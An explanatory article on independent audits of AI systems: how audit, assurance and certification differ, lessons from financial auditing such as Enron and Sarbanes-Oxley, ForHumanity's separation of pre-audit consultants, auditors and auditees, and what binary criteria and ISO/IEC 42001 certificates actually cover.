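# Independent audits of AI systems: the roles of pre-auditor, auditor and auditee, and what makes an audit credible

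## What an independent audit is and where the idea comes from

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside party (the auditor) checks the system, or the company behind it (the auditee), against written requirements called audit criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people may rely on. Accountants have worked this way since the nineteenth century, when they began examining company accounts for shareholders who could not inspect the books themselves. Lawmakers, researchers and a new auditing industry are now trying to apply the practice to AI, from software that ranks job applicants to the most capable general-purpose models.

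An independent audit is an attempt to give inside access to someone with no stake in the result. The company that builds an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and what worried the staff, but it also has sales and investment at stake. Customers and regulators mostly see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, notes that a company's own statements draw on inside access but come from an interested party, while outsiders may have no stake but usually cannot see enough to judge. Published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Even an honest company can misjudge its system, because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its own doubts.

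### Audit and its neighbouring terms

People use the word "audit" for very different things. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) found it used for journalists testing websites from outside, companies reviewing their own models, and joint projects with no safeguard against conflicts of interest.

*Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021), written for ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit rules for AI, separates five services: internal audit, audit, assurance, assessment and consulting. Under this scheme, an audit needs certified practitioners who are independent of the company, a written report for the public, and legal liability for an auditor who wrongly declares compliance. It also needs "binary" rules written by a third party, meaning rules that let the auditor decide conclusively whether the company complies. One example is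 a rule that all employees must receive training on a set curriculum. An auditor can establish whether they all did, and the company can still choose to teach them in a classroom or online. Advice on how to comply is left to assessors and consultants, who serve only the company. Carrier and Brown concluded that, by these criteria, most so-called AI audits up to 2021 were at best assessments or consulting.

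The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) sets fewer requirements for an AI audit. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines one as an independent evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. NTIA does not require binary rules, auditor liability or a public report, so an independent review of whether a system is "fair" and "explainable" could count as an audit under its definition. Carrier and Brown would call that review assurance, because such broad principles do not give a conclusive yes or no.

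Sources also disagree about what "assurance" means. Carrier and Brown use it for a service slightly less strict than an audit. NTIA uses it for a result, the justified confidence that a system works as claimed, and treats an audit as one tool for producing it. NTIA's sense is closer to that of accountants, who speak of *obtaining* assurance, and is less likely to confuse readers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives the word a third meaning, a voluntary, forward-looking effort at improvement, and reserves "audit" for backward-looking checks required for compliance.

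The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is over whether internal audit, in which a company's own staff do the checking, counts as independent. Carrier and Brown say it does. That is hard to accept if independence is supposed to give outsiders a reason to believe an audit's findings, because internal auditors may stand apart from the team they check but still work for the same employer. Internal audit can nevertheless be an excellent way to find faults. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposed a framework for internal audits of algorithms, notes that internal auditors in finance typically have unfettered access to records and people. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

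Several other terms overlap with "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* uses *evaluation* for measuring or describing some property of a system or organisation, such as a model's skill at hacking, and *verification* for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's statement that it ran a particular test. *Assessment* is the general word for either or both, however informal, so audits are only a small share of assessments.

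*Conformity assessment* is a term from product standards. NIST's *Conformity Assessment*, a lexicon entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and lists testing, inspection, certification and accreditation among its forms. NTIA considers an audit broader, because an auditor may also examine whether a system deserves trust in ways its maker never claimed. *Certification*, as defined in ANSI's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, is a third party's attestation that a product, process or person meets specified requirements. An auditor can finish an audit without issuing a certificate. *Accreditation* is a similar attestation that a body is competent to test or certify.

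NIST describes the first party as generally the supplier and the second party as the purchaser or user. A third party is independent of both and, according to NIST's archived page *Learn the Basics*, "has no interest in transactions between the two parties". NTIA also departs from this scheme by including a "contracted second party" in its list of who might audit a system. The difference can mislead, because a buyer testing software before purchase has good reason to find its faults, while a contractor paid by the seller may not.

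### Three parties and two levels of assurance

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might tell employers that the product treats women and men alike. Employers cannot easily check this, and rejected applicants cannot check it at all, so the vendor hires an audit firm. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's international standard for assurance work outside ordinary accounts, calls the vendor the "responsible party" and the audit firm the "practitioner". The employers, applicants and regulators who will read the report are the "intended users". The practitioner's conclusion has to raise the confidence of intended users *other than the responsible party*. If the vendor is the only reader, the work is advice, and the standard expressly excludes consulting.

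Suppose the vendor states that the software put forward 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women last year, making women's selection rate 0.8 of men's. The auditor has to find out which version of the software produced those figures, where the records came from and what "put forward" means, and then check the arithmetic. Lam and colleagues drew up criteria of this kind for hiring software. These require the vendor to define the tool and the data set, say which outcomes count as positive, and make someone accountable for the risk of bias. They also point out that if the software spreads candidates over several pages, recruiters may contact mainly those on the first page, which a single ratio based on who "passed" will not show.

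In this example the vendor measures and the auditor checks, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Lam and colleagues prefer to have the vendor measure because, they argue, auditors who run the tests lack the distance to judge their own testing. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. They all worked for a company that sells bias audits, which they disclose.

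The weak point of the three-party arrangement is that the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, while the applicants, who are among the people the audit should protect, do neither. Financial audits have the same structure, and the profession responds by giving auditors a duty that outranks the contract. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Its basic standard, *AS 1000* (2024), states that auditors' obligation to protect investors "transcends" their relationship with the company's management. Lam and colleagues consider an AI auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays but rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest apply.

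How much confidence the report can give depends on how much work went into it. The IAASB bases its levels of assurance on "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Information is materially misstated when it is wrong by enough to matter to its readers.

- **Reasonable assurance** requires the practitioner to bring that risk down to an acceptably low level. The conclusion is a positive opinion: the vendor's selection rates are fairly stated. To get there, an auditor of the hiring software would probably want the underlying records and would recalculate the rates from them.
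- **Limited assurance** leaves a higher risk in place and involves less work, perhaps interviews, a reading of the documents and a check that the figures are plausible. The conclusion takes a negative form: nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material misstatement.

An employer who reads only that the software "passed an independent audit" cannot tell which of these is meant, and neither is a guarantee. The PCAOB describes even reasonable assurance as "a high level of assurance", not absolute assurance.

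### The model from finance

*Auditing of AI* (2024) traces modern auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give investors accounts that an auditor had checked. Professional managers had come to control large companies, and shareholders needed a way to hold them to account. Foreign investment in American railways later increased the demand for audits.

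Auditors have had to adapt to automation before. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, when companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law against foreign bribery pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves.

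Advocates of AI audits want to copy several features of financial auditing. Companies keep their accounts under common, public rules, such as the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in the United States or the International Financial Reporting Standards elsewhere. The law requires listed companies to be audited, and auditors are accountable for false statements. ForHumanity argued in Communications of the ACM that these features let an auditor say "prove it" to the company, while everyone else can rely on the auditor's conclusion instead of doing the work themselves.

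All of this depends on people believing that the auditor is independent. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that accurate accounts are not enough if the public does not also see them as accurate, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cites that passage in its rules. The PCAOB therefore requires independence both "in fact and in appearance", so an auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

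Enron, an American energy company, became the standard example of what happens when an auditor loses its independence. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron in audit fees and another $27 million in consulting fees. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) links these double fees, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client, to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Neither company survived the scandal. Andersen was reviewing arrangements it had helped design, a conflict known as self-review, and it also stood to lose a lot of income if it objected.

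Congress responded in 2002 with *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the PCAOB and made it unlawful for an accounting firm to sell certain other services to a listed company while auditing it. The U.S. Congress named eight kinds:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
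- management or personnel functions
- brokerage and investment banking
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB may add others by regulation. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years, and a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A committee of the company's board now appoints the auditor.

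The Act allows an auditor some income from the client beyond the audit fee. An auditor may sell the client tax advice, for instance, if the board's audit committee approves in advance. Carrier and Brown, who misdate the Act to 2001, wrongly describe it as forbidding all such income. Congress also let auditees continue to pay their auditors, and it ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms from time to time, but did not require them to do so. It did fund the PCAOB and the body that sets accounting standards through a general levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value, so neither depends on the goodwill of a particular company.

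### How far the analogy holds

ForHumanity's essay presents Enron as an extreme outlier and says "99.99%" of audits pass without incident. It gives no source for the figure, and the lack of an incident is weak evidence of a good audit, since an auditor who never looked would also report nothing wrong.

In May 2024, long after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, the SEC (2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews that went into more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The commission found that staff, at the owner's direction, had copied working papers from earlier engagements and changed only the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody carried out. The firm had 369 clients with public filings in that period, and at least three quarters of those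 filings contained work that fell short of PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million and accepted permanent suspension from practice before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

Lesser failings are more common. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, a misunderstanding the profession calls the expectations gap. The sociologist Michael Power described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification". He also saw a regress in it, because once people shift their trust from the company to the auditor, somebody has to check the auditor. Finance has an inspectorate to do this, but Borgers still produced sham audits for two and a half years.

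AI auditing has no settled equivalent of accounting standards. In the hiring example, experts disagree about which mathematical definition of fairness is right. Two competent auditors could examine the same software under different definitions and reach opposite conclusions, both correct by their own criteria. Financial auditors also choose among four kinds of opinion with fixed meanings, one of which is a formal refusal to give an opinion. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted counterpart for AI. Research has not yet filled the gap. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents, most of them academic papers, on audits that cover the wider system as well as the AI model. Nearly two thirds proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals came in more than 28 different forms. An AI system is also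 less stable than the accounts for a closed financial year, because a vendor can update its software the week after the auditor signs.

The missing standards make bad auditors harder to catch. PCAOB standards spell out what an auditor must do and record, so the SEC could show that Borgers had failed to meet them. Where no such standard exists for AI, an auditor who recycled last year's file might break a contract or a general law against fraud, but would not be breaking a professional rule. Lam and colleagues, writing from experience in the field, also warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor who is easiest to satisfy. Because little stops competitors from making their audits easy to pass, a firm that follows stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing business.

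## How pre-audit work, the audit and the auditee's own compliance differ

A company preparing for its first AI audit usually needs advice, and auditors are often the people best placed to give it. Arthur Andersen's collapse showed the danger of buying advice and an audit from the same firm. ForHumanity has developed the most complete scheme for separating the two. Its founder divided the work among six parties in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021).

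The auditor, the auditee and the pre-audit service provider deal directly with one another. The pre-audit service provider is a consultancy or software vendor that helps the auditee prepare for the audit. In the background, ForHumanity writes the criteria and trains auditors, a national accreditation service vets the audit firms, and governments make and enforce the law.

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) contains the working rules. A successful audit under these rules ends in a certificate, so the auditor is also a certification body. The table below combines the role guide and the manual.

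| | Pre-audit service provider | Auditor | Auditee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | With the auditee only | With the auditee, on behalf of the public or other intended users | Signs both contracts |
| **Feedback to the company** | Direct | None, according to the role guide: the result is compliant or non-compliant | Receives advice from one and a result from the other |
| **Confidentiality** | Works privately for the auditee | Discloses the result as local rules require | Keeps its dealings with the provider confidential and makes the public disclosures |
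| **Power to certify** | None, and gives no guarantee of passing | Issues, refuses and withdraws certificates | None |
| **Accreditation** | Depends on local rules | Required, under each country's system | Does not apply |
| **Liability for a false finding of compliance** | None | Liable | Responsible for anything it failed to disclose to the auditor |

A consultant who wrongly tells a client that it is ready for an audit may lose the client, while an auditor who wrongly certifies it may be liable to the people who relied on the certificate. The extent of that liability depends on the contract and local law, because ForHumanity's guide cannot create legal liability.

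Liability gives auditors a reason to refuse a certificate that a paying client badly wants, but it can also drive auditors away. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) points out that an auditor can take due care and still be wrong, for example by giving a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, which then causes an accident. The paper suggests considering exemptions or insurance, because few people would accept the work if the burden were too heavy. Three of its six authors worked for Deloitte's Japanese firm and so had an interest in how much liability auditors bear. Their concern is still reasonable, because without settled standards auditors cannot easily know what a court would count as due care. ForHumanity makes auditors liable for "false assertions of compliance" without separating honest mistakes from negligence or fraud.

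### What the auditee must do itself

A company that hires a consultant and an auditor still has all its own duties, starting with defining the target of evaluation. In ForHumanity's example from a data-protection scheme, the company draws a diagram of where personal data enter and leave, describes the AI component and its purpose, states where the processing happens, and justifies leaving out any connected system. For the hiring-software company, the target might include everything from the arrival of an application to the ranked list that a recruiter sees. In a hypothetical audit of recruitment software, Ema and colleagues also include the training data, such as past personnel records, and the underlying database.

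If the auditee decides what the audit covers, it could submit its ranking model and leave out the program that reads CVs, even if that program garbles foreign qualifications. ForHumanity therefore requires the audit's scope to be defined in a way that will not mislead outsiders, and the auditor and auditee must write that definition into their contract. Under ForHumanity's UK data-protection scheme, a supplier of an AI component also needs its own certificate. Ema and colleagues expect audits that span several companies to be hard in practice, because existing contracts are an obstacle and it may be unclear who pays.

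The company must also disclose every relevant system to the auditor. Carrier's 2021 guide mentioned only "all systems"; later wording added components and supporting infrastructure. Auditors depend heavily on this pledge. BABL AI, the audit firm where Lam and colleagues worked, concedes in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that companies can still lie, hide problems or alter test results without its auditors noticing.

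ForHumanity requires a company to have one committee for algorithmic risk and another for ethics, and some schemes add a specialist committee, for example on children's data. A small company can instead give a committee's duties to one senior officer. The auditor then draws up a "Duty Designation Letter" listing the criteria the officer takes over. The board, the chief executive and the officer sign it, and the audit report has to mention the added risk. Designers, committee members and top managers also need at least two or three hours of training a year, on subjects such as people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

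Much of the remaining work is record-keeping. The company must have written policies and be able to show that staff follow them. If the hiring-software company decides to stop scoring gaps in employment, it needs minutes that record the arguments on each side, a note of the risk it accepted, and proof that engineers made the change. The company is also responsible for all public disclosures.

A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. During that time the company has to keep its monitoring running and watch for changes to the criteria. It must normally meet any changed criteria by the next annual audit. A takeover, a complaint or a regulator's intervention may mean the system needs a new certificate early.

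The auditor can send a written warning if the company misuses the certification mark, breaks the contract or comes under investigation for possible fraud in its evidence. It can withdraw the certificate after regulatory action, a lost lawsuit over the system, a material change in governance or actual fraud. The auditor can choose either response for five other problems: missing records, lapsed monitoring, missed performance thresholds, a reported data breach, and drift, meaning that the system or its use no longer matches what the auditor examined. This choice allows a measured response to a small lapse, but an auditor who hopes for next year's fee has a reason to prefer the warning.

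### Keeping advice and judgement apart

ForHumanity lets a licensed firm sell both preparation and audits, but not to the same client within a 12-month period. The ban also covers the firm's contractors and subcontractors. An auditor may not sell an audit client any other service. ForHumanity attributes the ban on other services to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is less strict.

The 12-month rule guards against self-review. If a consultancy designed the hiring-software company's bias test in March and audited it in June, its auditors, unlike those from another firm, could fail the test only by admitting that their colleagues had sold the client poor work.

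ForHumanity allows mixed firms. One reason to do so is the shortage Ema and colleagues see of people who understand auditing, AI, law and ethics well enough to do this work. BABL AI also reports that all its auditors have done risk and bias assessments for other clients, which it considers necessary for recognising good practice.

Other professions use the same interval. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, presumes that auditors lack objectivity about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. go2HR's *COR Auditor Code of Ethics* (2023), which covers workplace-safety audits in British Columbia, bars external auditors from auditing a company where they have worked in the past year. Those rules apply to individuals, while ForHumanity's applies to a whole firm. The manual gives no reason for choosing a year.

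Two separate firms can create a similar problem even if neither reviews its own work. Suppose a consultancy sends an auditor ten clients a year. If the auditor fails several of them, the consultancy may send the next ten elsewhere. ForHumanity forbids pre-auditors and auditors to "regularly guide clients to each other excessively". Its stated concern is that they will grow too comfortable with each other's processes and expectations, and the audits will become less diligent.

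That wording would be hard to enforce because the rule sets no limit on the number of referrals and does not mention payment for them. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, lists sales commissions for new clients among the threats to impartiality. It applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. EquanimGRC, a small compliance-software vendor, promises in its *Trust Charter / Auditor independence* (2026) to take no referral fees and to keep no list of preferred auditors. A vendor's promise is weak evidence of its behaviour, but an investigator could establish whether a fee was paid more easily than whether referrals were "excessive".

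Some companies already use separate firms for advice and certification. Cedars Digital (2026), a technology company in Singapore, announced that SGS had certified its AI management system and that Deloitte had advised the company. Using two firms prevents self-review, but readers would also need to know how a client found its auditor to rule out steering by the adviser.

### One company from preparation to renewal

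Suppose the hiring-software company brings in a consultancy in January. According to ForHumanity's *Projects*, a list of its schemes, a general governance scheme is the prerequisite for the rest, and a working group has defined 62 uses of automated tools in employment. ForHumanity's *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026), which covers such tools under EU rules, was still a draft in January 2026. The consultancy may explain all this, run a mock audit, draft policies, recommend a bias test and train staff, but the company's managers decide what to adopt.

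The audit begins in April. The auditor and the company agree on the boundary, the expected evidence and the dates of any tests, and the auditor writes them into a plan. From then on, the auditor may request records, interview staff, watch a test and ask what a document means, but may not help rewrite it. The consultancy can still help the company assemble its evidence, but has no say in whether the evidence is good enough.

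The auditor now finds that all the bias-test records concern version 3 of the software, while customers use version 4. If the criteria require tests of the version in use, the auditor has to refuse the certificate, even if the company meets every other requirement. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, its current summary of the scheme, rules out partial certification. The auditor's report can state that records for version 4 are missing. The company and its consultancy are responsible for choosing the test and writing its procedure.

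In May they test version 4 and find that it puts forward 30 of every 100 men but only 21 of every 100 women, a ratio of 0.7. Whether this counts as a possible adverse impact may depend on a threshold that the company sets itself. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), written for organisations that buy AI systems, has an ethics committee set the fairness threshold and gives 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. If the hiring scheme works the same way, version 4 would fall below an 80% threshold but not a 70% one. The consultancy may recommend a threshold and help to change the model. The auditor may only check that the committee set a threshold, recorded its reasons and acted on the result.

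The consultancy finishes in June, and in July the auditor examines the new records and issues a certificate. When renewal falls due the following July, the same auditor may return. The consultancy may also bid for the audit, because its last work for the company ended more than 12 months earlier, but it would then be judging a bias test it designed. Carrier's guide flatly prohibits a pre-auditor from auditing its own client, but this would prevent the problem only if "client" includes former clients. A rule barring a firm from the audit for as long as its work remains in the target of evaluation would close the gap.

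### Where the roles blur

Before BABL AI accepts an audit, it asks the prospective client questions to find out whether the client has tested its tools sufficiently. If the client needs more preparation, BABL AI provides guidance and starts the audit once the client meets the entry conditions. The firm's auditors hold ForHumanity certificates and follow ForHumanity's code of ethics, so it is fair to judge this practice by ForHumanity's rules.

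An auditor has to do some screening, because it must understand a system before examining it. Lam and colleagues include a question about past bias testing in the scoping stage of their procedure. But ForHumanity defines pre-audit work broadly, to include any "assessment, remediation, or other services designed to aid or enable audit compliance". A firm that tells a vendor it has no bias tests, and that the audit requires them, is only repeating the published criteria. If the firm also explains which groups to compare and how to treat missing data, it is much closer to consulting, and on a strict reading should not audit that vendor for 12 months. BABL AI does not specify how detailed its guidance is.

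An auditor that screens clients and sends unready ones away to prepare will probably pass most of those that come back, so a high pass rate does not necessarily mean that its audits are lax.

Software that prepares evidence raises a different difficulty. Carrier allows pre-audit providers to sell "compliance-in-a-box" products, and ForHumanity offers a separate licence for software platforms. Such a platform might supply policy templates, collect logs and arrange the evidence under the relevant criteria. This saves the company work, but the auditor may end up judging the quality of the template. Two companies with the same product could present nearly identical policies even though only one follows them. ForHumanity partly addresses this by letting auditors test some things directly, for example by watching a company restore its data from a backup. BABL AI's online portal, where clients upload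 their documents, is less of a problem as long as it only stores the evidence and does not help to write it.

ForHumanity is least consistent about feedback. Carrier's guide rules out any "feedback loop" from the auditor to the company, and the manual reprints that rule. Yet the manual also requires an auditor who refuses a certificate to list the deficiencies, and a written warning has to include the expected remedy. When the criteria change, the auditor may offer "compliance guidance". The auditor also drafts the Duty Designation Letter, which counts as evidence that the company has met the committee requirement.

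Auditors have good reason to give some feedback. An auditor who has just found a fault may understand it better than anyone at the company, and rejected applicants gain nothing if the company spends three months rediscovering it. A small company may be unable to pay one firm to find the fault and another to explain it. Giving reasons also makes a result easier to challenge, because a company can hardly dispute a finding of "non-compliant" that comes with no explanation.

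The case against feedback is that an auditor who proposes a remedy will have to judge it at the next audit, when calling it inadequate means admitting to bad advice. Feedback can also turn into bargaining, because a company that can ask whether the auditor would accept an alternative can keep suggesting others until the auditor says yes. Readers of the certificate will never learn about the earlier attempts.

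An auditor's feedback can become design work if it is too specific. An auditor who reports that monthly monitoring stopped in March tells the company what to fix without designing anything. But an auditor who recommends giving less weight to unbroken employment has begun to redesign the product, and would be checking their own design a year later. Companies that need help with design can get it from a consultancy or from their own internal auditors, who, as Ema and colleagues note, may work with developers from the planning stage.

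BABL AI's three possible results are "Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail". "Minor Remediations" is useful to a client with a small defect, but under ForHumanity's all-or-nothing rule that client would remain non-compliant until it fixed the defect.

### ForHumanity's own position

ForHumanity describes itself as independent of auditors and pre-auditors, but it collects fees from both. It charges individuals for certification as auditors, and firms that use its criteria commercially owe it licence fees when they receive revenue. ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* allows licensees to use its logo to advertise either audits or "remediation services". ForHumanity therefore earns more when firms sell more audits and pre-audit work, and it would lose money by suspending a large audit firm. Its board also votes on the audit standards every quarter.

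ForHumanity has some safeguards. Anyone may join and comment on draft criteria, and the licence terms are non-negotiable and the same for everyone. ForHumanity can also inspect an auditor's reports and working papers, but it depends partly on fees from the firms it inspects. The PCAOB avoids that dependence by charging listed companies a levy. In Carrier's design, the national accreditation service is supposed to review ForHumanity as well as the audit firms, but this outside check works only where a government body agrees to do it.

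Auditees and auditors can also appeal to ForHumanity to amend or suspend a criterion. The executive director responds, sometimes with the help of a small committee of ForHumanity's fellows, and an appeal has effect for one year. The director must consider the best interest of humanity, the auditee's ability to reduce its risks and the auditor's ability to limit the risk of giving assurance. The manual gives job applicants and other affected people no equivalent right of appeal.

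The certificates that ForHumanity gives to individuals could confuse customers. *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (2025), a press release, announced that the founder of the hiring platform EmployJoy.ai had become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor. The training may well improve the product, but Ye could not audit it independently. A customer who saw "certified auditor" beside the platform's name might assume that an independent auditor had audited it.

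The 2023 manual still appears to be current. ForHumanity's *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* was on its website in May 2026, and the July 2026 procurement guidance repeats most of the manual's list of acceptable evidence.

There appears to be no public count or register of the AI systems certified under the scheme, so it is unclear how often anyone has used it. Carrier's guide provides for lists of certified individuals and accredited firms, but does not make anyone responsible for listing certified systems. A rejected applicant wanting to check a vendor's certificate would probably have to start with the vendor's own disclosures. In August 2026, ForHumanity still described its data-protection scheme as submitted to the European authorities and available "if approved". Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is further along. UKAS, Britain's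 national accreditation service, has already accredited the certification body BSI to carry it out.

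## What an AI audit is measured against

An audit certificate is of little use to a customer who does not know which criteria the auditor applied. The hiring-software company could pass four audits, each using a different kind of criteria, and each pass would mean something different.

One kind of audit measures how the software behaves. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that "the system is fair" does not meet these requirements. Brown instead proposes the criterion that the system selects people from different demographic groups at balanced rates, within a tolerance set by a named standard. For the hiring company, the criterion might be that women's selection rate is at least 0.8 of men's, the kind of ratio used in New York City's bias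 audits. A pass means that the tested version met the threshold on the tested data. An update or a different pool of applicants could produce another result. Systems that generate text are harder to measure because the same input can produce different outputs, and auditors have not settled how many outputs are enough to test.

An auditor can instead examine how the company manages its AI work. Under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must define a process for assessing what its AI could do to individuals, groups and societies (ISO/IEC, 2023). A pass means the process exists and the company follows it, though the assessment itself might find that the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

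Legal requirements can concern behaviour or management. For example, the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated output to carry a machine-readable mark, one of the duties that Davis and colleagues list, and an auditor can check files for it. The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to run a quality management system. A pass means that the company meets the requirement as the auditor interprets it. A court may interpret it differently, and a lawful system can still have faults that the legislators did not foresee.

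The fourth yardstick is the company's own published promises. If its website says it repeats its bias test before every release, the auditor can compare the release dates with the test dates. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) includes a similar question in its list for auditors, asking whether the system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed". A pass means that the company kept its promises. But because the company writes those promises, it can weaken them before the next audit, and it cannot fail if it makes none.

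Accountants may presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body issued them. According to Brown, most AI audits still use criteria written for the particular audit, so the auditor has to assess the criteria as well as the company.

### Yes-or-no criteria

ForHumanity tries to remove that burden with binary criteria, reasoning that auditors who face an ambiguous rule will presume non-compliance to be safe. It builds each criterion around one of three verbs. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

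| Verb | What satisfies the criterion | Example for the hiring-software vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Shall** | Doing what the criterion requires | "Shall test each version for bias": the vendor produces a test of the current version |
| **Should** | Doing it, or recording why the company accepted the risk of not doing it | "Should retest every quarter": the vendor retests, or explains in writing why a yearly test is tolerable |
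| **May** | Recording the choice, with its pros and cons | "May show applicants their scores": the vendor records what it decided and the arguments on each side |

ForHumanity reserves "shall" for legal and regulatory requirements and for protections it considers non-negotiable, and only where companies can feasibly comply. The other two verbs give companies a lot of discretion. Two vendors could hold the same certificate but make opposite choices on every "should", and a customer who saw only the certificates could not tell them apart. The written reasons still have some value, because a manager who has signed a statement that yearly testing is enough will later find it hard to deny having known the risk.

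The main argument for yes-or-no questions concerns the auditor's liability. If an auditor certifies that software is "adequately safe", a court may re-examine that judgement years later, after someone has been harmed, but an auditor who certifies that the vendor tested version 4 on 3 May can point to the record. In 2024, NTIA reported one commenter's view that audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry if auditors can be liable for false assurance. A footnote identifies the commenter as ForHumanity, so the passage is not independent support for ForHumanity's design.

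Critics can object that such questions favour paperwork over outcomes, because it is easy to ask whether a policy, a committee or a set of minutes exists. Rejected applicants care more about whether the software judged them well, which is a matter of degree. NTIA's list includes whether a system is fit for its purpose and whether it has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", and neither question has a yes-or-no answer until someone decides how much is enough. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA accepts that an audit may have to weigh several factors, and considers it critical that the auditor disclose the scope and method.

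The objection is stronger against the criteria people tend to write than against the yes-or-no form. "At least 0.8" is a yes-or-no criterion that measures an outcome. The difficulty is who chooses the 0.8. If the company's own ethics committee does, and the auditor checks only that the committee chose a number and acted on it, the audit is again checking paperwork. A single threshold also hides differences in degree, since 0.79 and 0.5 both fail while 0.8 and 1.0 both pass.

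A team at Carnegie Mellon University prefers grades to yes-or-no criteria. Its framework, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, includes a "maturity matrix" that describes several levels of practice for each stage of an AI system's life and covers both how a team worked and what resulted. The researchers tried the framework on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, and also interviewed practitioners. They report that it found problems specific to each system. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the researchers were testing their own framework and did not set out to compare the two approaches. Grades show a company where to improve, but a buyer who has to accept or reject the product must still choose a minimum passing grade.

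### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has satisfied a certifying body that its AI management system meets the standard. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which the organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The standard dates from December 2023 and applies to organisations of any size. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation must document what the system covers, set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its risks by a repeatable method, choose controls to deal with them and carry out internal audits. *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from the certifying body DQS, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance.

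None of these steps sets how safe or fair a model has to be. The hiring-software vendor decides which risks are acceptable. ISO/IEC supplies a list of reference controls, but the vendor may leave one out if it documents a justification, such as its own risk assessment finding the control unnecessary. Designated managers then accept the remaining risk. If no law sets a higher minimum, a vendor that tolerates a selection ratio of 0.7 and one that insists on 0.9 can both hold valid certificates.

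Brown argues that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a biased hiring model, and that a management system audit "will not catch that". Brown was writing for BABL AI, which sells audits of individual systems and so gains if customers find management certificates insufficient. "Will not" is a little strong, since an auditor sampling records might find a bad test result. But that is not the purpose of the audit, and the text of the standard supports Brown's main point. ISO makes the two kinds of audit easier to confuse by describing the standard on its help pages as a way to ensure "ethical, transparent, and secure AI use".

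A management certificate covers whether the vendor has a working routine for checking version 5, which a test of version 4 cannot show. A customer signing a five-year contract might reasonably want both the certificate and the test.

### Rules for the certifying bodies

Since July 2025, the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under the new standard, a certifying body may not advise the clients it certifies on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management (ISO/IEC, 2025). It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

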